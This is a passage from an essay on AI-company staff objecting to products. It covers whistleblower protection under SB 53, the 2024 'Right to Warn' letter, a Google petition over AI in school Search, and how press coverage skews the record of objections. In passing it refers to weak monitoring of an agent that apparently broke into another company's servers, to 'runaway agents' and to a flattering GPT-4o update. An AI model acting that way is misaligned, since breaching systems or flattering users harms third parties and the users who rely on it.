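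The three researchers might well count as covered employees. The Act could help them if they could show that OpenAI fired them for warning their managers about a catastrophic danger. It would help them much less if OpenAI fired them for what they told Redwood or METR, because neither is a protected recipient. The two employees who warned about monitoring did tell protected recipients, but they would have needed reasonable cause to believe that poor monitoring created a catastrophic risk, and a break-in at another company's servers could fall well short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

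SB 53 would not protect an engineer on the team behind the refund agent, because her employer didn't train the model and a refund policy won't injure 50 people. A broader California law protects employees who tell a government agency or a manager about conduct they reasonably believe is illegal. This would help if the agent broke consumer or discrimination law, but many of the harms that practitioners worry about are legal.

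In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for more protection than SB 53 provides. They signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports.

Public disclosure calls for caution because information about a model's dangers can include security flaws or instructions that criminals could use, and an employee may misjudge what is safe to publish. There is less reason for caution when the recipient is a qualified evaluator to whom the company has already given access. Adding approved evaluators to the list of recipients would close much of the gap without giving everyone a right to publish.

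### Google Search in schools

Staff don't need to reveal any secrets to object to a policy their employer has already announced. In November 2026, Google said it would switch off Search and its AI assistant Gemini by default on the accounts of pupils up to the end of secondary school, though schools could turn them back on. But Google has built AI into Search, so a school that wants no AI has to do without Google Search.

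More than 540 Google employees and contractors signed a petition asking the company to offer schools Search without AI, according to *Google staff push back on cutting off Search for schools* (Constantin, 2026). The Alphabet Workers Union organised the petition and addressed it to Google's chief executive and its heads of Search and education.

The petitioners asked for a change to one feature, a far smaller demand than dropping a military customer. They also argued on commercial grounds that cutting schools off "will not help persuade our users" and that schools might respond by "shutting out Google products altogether". Managers should find this argument easier to accept than a complaint about children's welfare. Google has a lot to lose, because its ChromeOS operating system ran on 58% of the laptops and tablets shipped to US schools in the previous year.

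The petition has led to no known change. Google didn't immediately comment when Bloomberg reported the story on 19 November. Two days later, the petition had more than 550 signatures, and parents and educators had protested outside Google offices in six cities (Carrillo and Schmitz, 2026, *Google employees protest AI in schools policy*). Even if every signatory were an employee, they would make up less than one in 300 of the parent company's workforce.

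If Google does give way, even quickly, it will be hard to credit the staff's petition, because several outside groups wanted the same thing and some had spoken up first. In July, the campaign group Common Sense Media had called Google's AI Search an "unacceptable risk" for students. Parents and schools had already criticised the policy, and Senator Ed Markey had written on 9 November to ask whether schools could keep Search with the AI switched off. Information from inside the company about how easily engineers could separate the AI from Search might still have made a difference.

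### Objections that leave no trace

Each of these cases became public for a particular reason. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update because users had seen it go wrong. The press covered adult mode because Altman had announced it, and the Google petition concerns a published policy. GPT-6.1 Astra is unusual because reporters learned about it while it was unreleased, but its developer is one of the most closely watched companies in the world.

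If OpenAI had listened to its testers in April 2025 and held the update back, users would have kept the old version and noticed nothing. OpenAI expected the update to be so subtle that it didn't announce it properly even at launch, so it is unlikely to have announced a decision not to launch. The testers would have prevented the harm without anyone outside the company knowing.

Companies have little reason to disclose faults in a product that customers never saw. Competitors could learn from the details, and lawyers could use them to argue that the company knew about a danger. Staff whose objections succeed also have no grievance to take to a journalist.

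Confidentiality agreements also hide failed objections. Signatories of the 2024 letter said broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. About half of them signed anonymously. But someone whose warning the company ignored has a stronger motive to risk speaking out, and reporters will look for that person if the product causes harm.

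If the press hears about failed objections more often than successful ones, the public record can greatly understate how often objections succeed. In an invented example, staff at many companies object to 100 unreleased products, and 40 of the objections succeed. If the press hears about one success and six of the 60 failures, the public record will contain seven cases with a success rate of 14%, compared with the true rate of 40%.

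Companies can also raise the apparent success rate by publicising cases where objections worked. If executives publicised five more of these, the record would contain six successes and six failures, an apparent rate of 50%. Google, Microsoft and IBM did something like this when they told Reuters about deals their review committees had turned down. On balance, public cases probably make objections look less effective than they are, at least for small faults that a team can fix before launch.

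The record is also skewed toward famous companies and dramatic subjects. Reporters write about erotic chatbots and runaway agents, but a refund agent sold to a few hundred shops is unlikely to attract much attention, whatever its engineers said about it in meetings. None of the product disputes described here was mainly about people losing their jobs to an agent, but employees may still raise the subject. If a product manager limited what an agent could do so that a client would keep its support staff, customers would see an agent with fewer features and have no way of knowing why.
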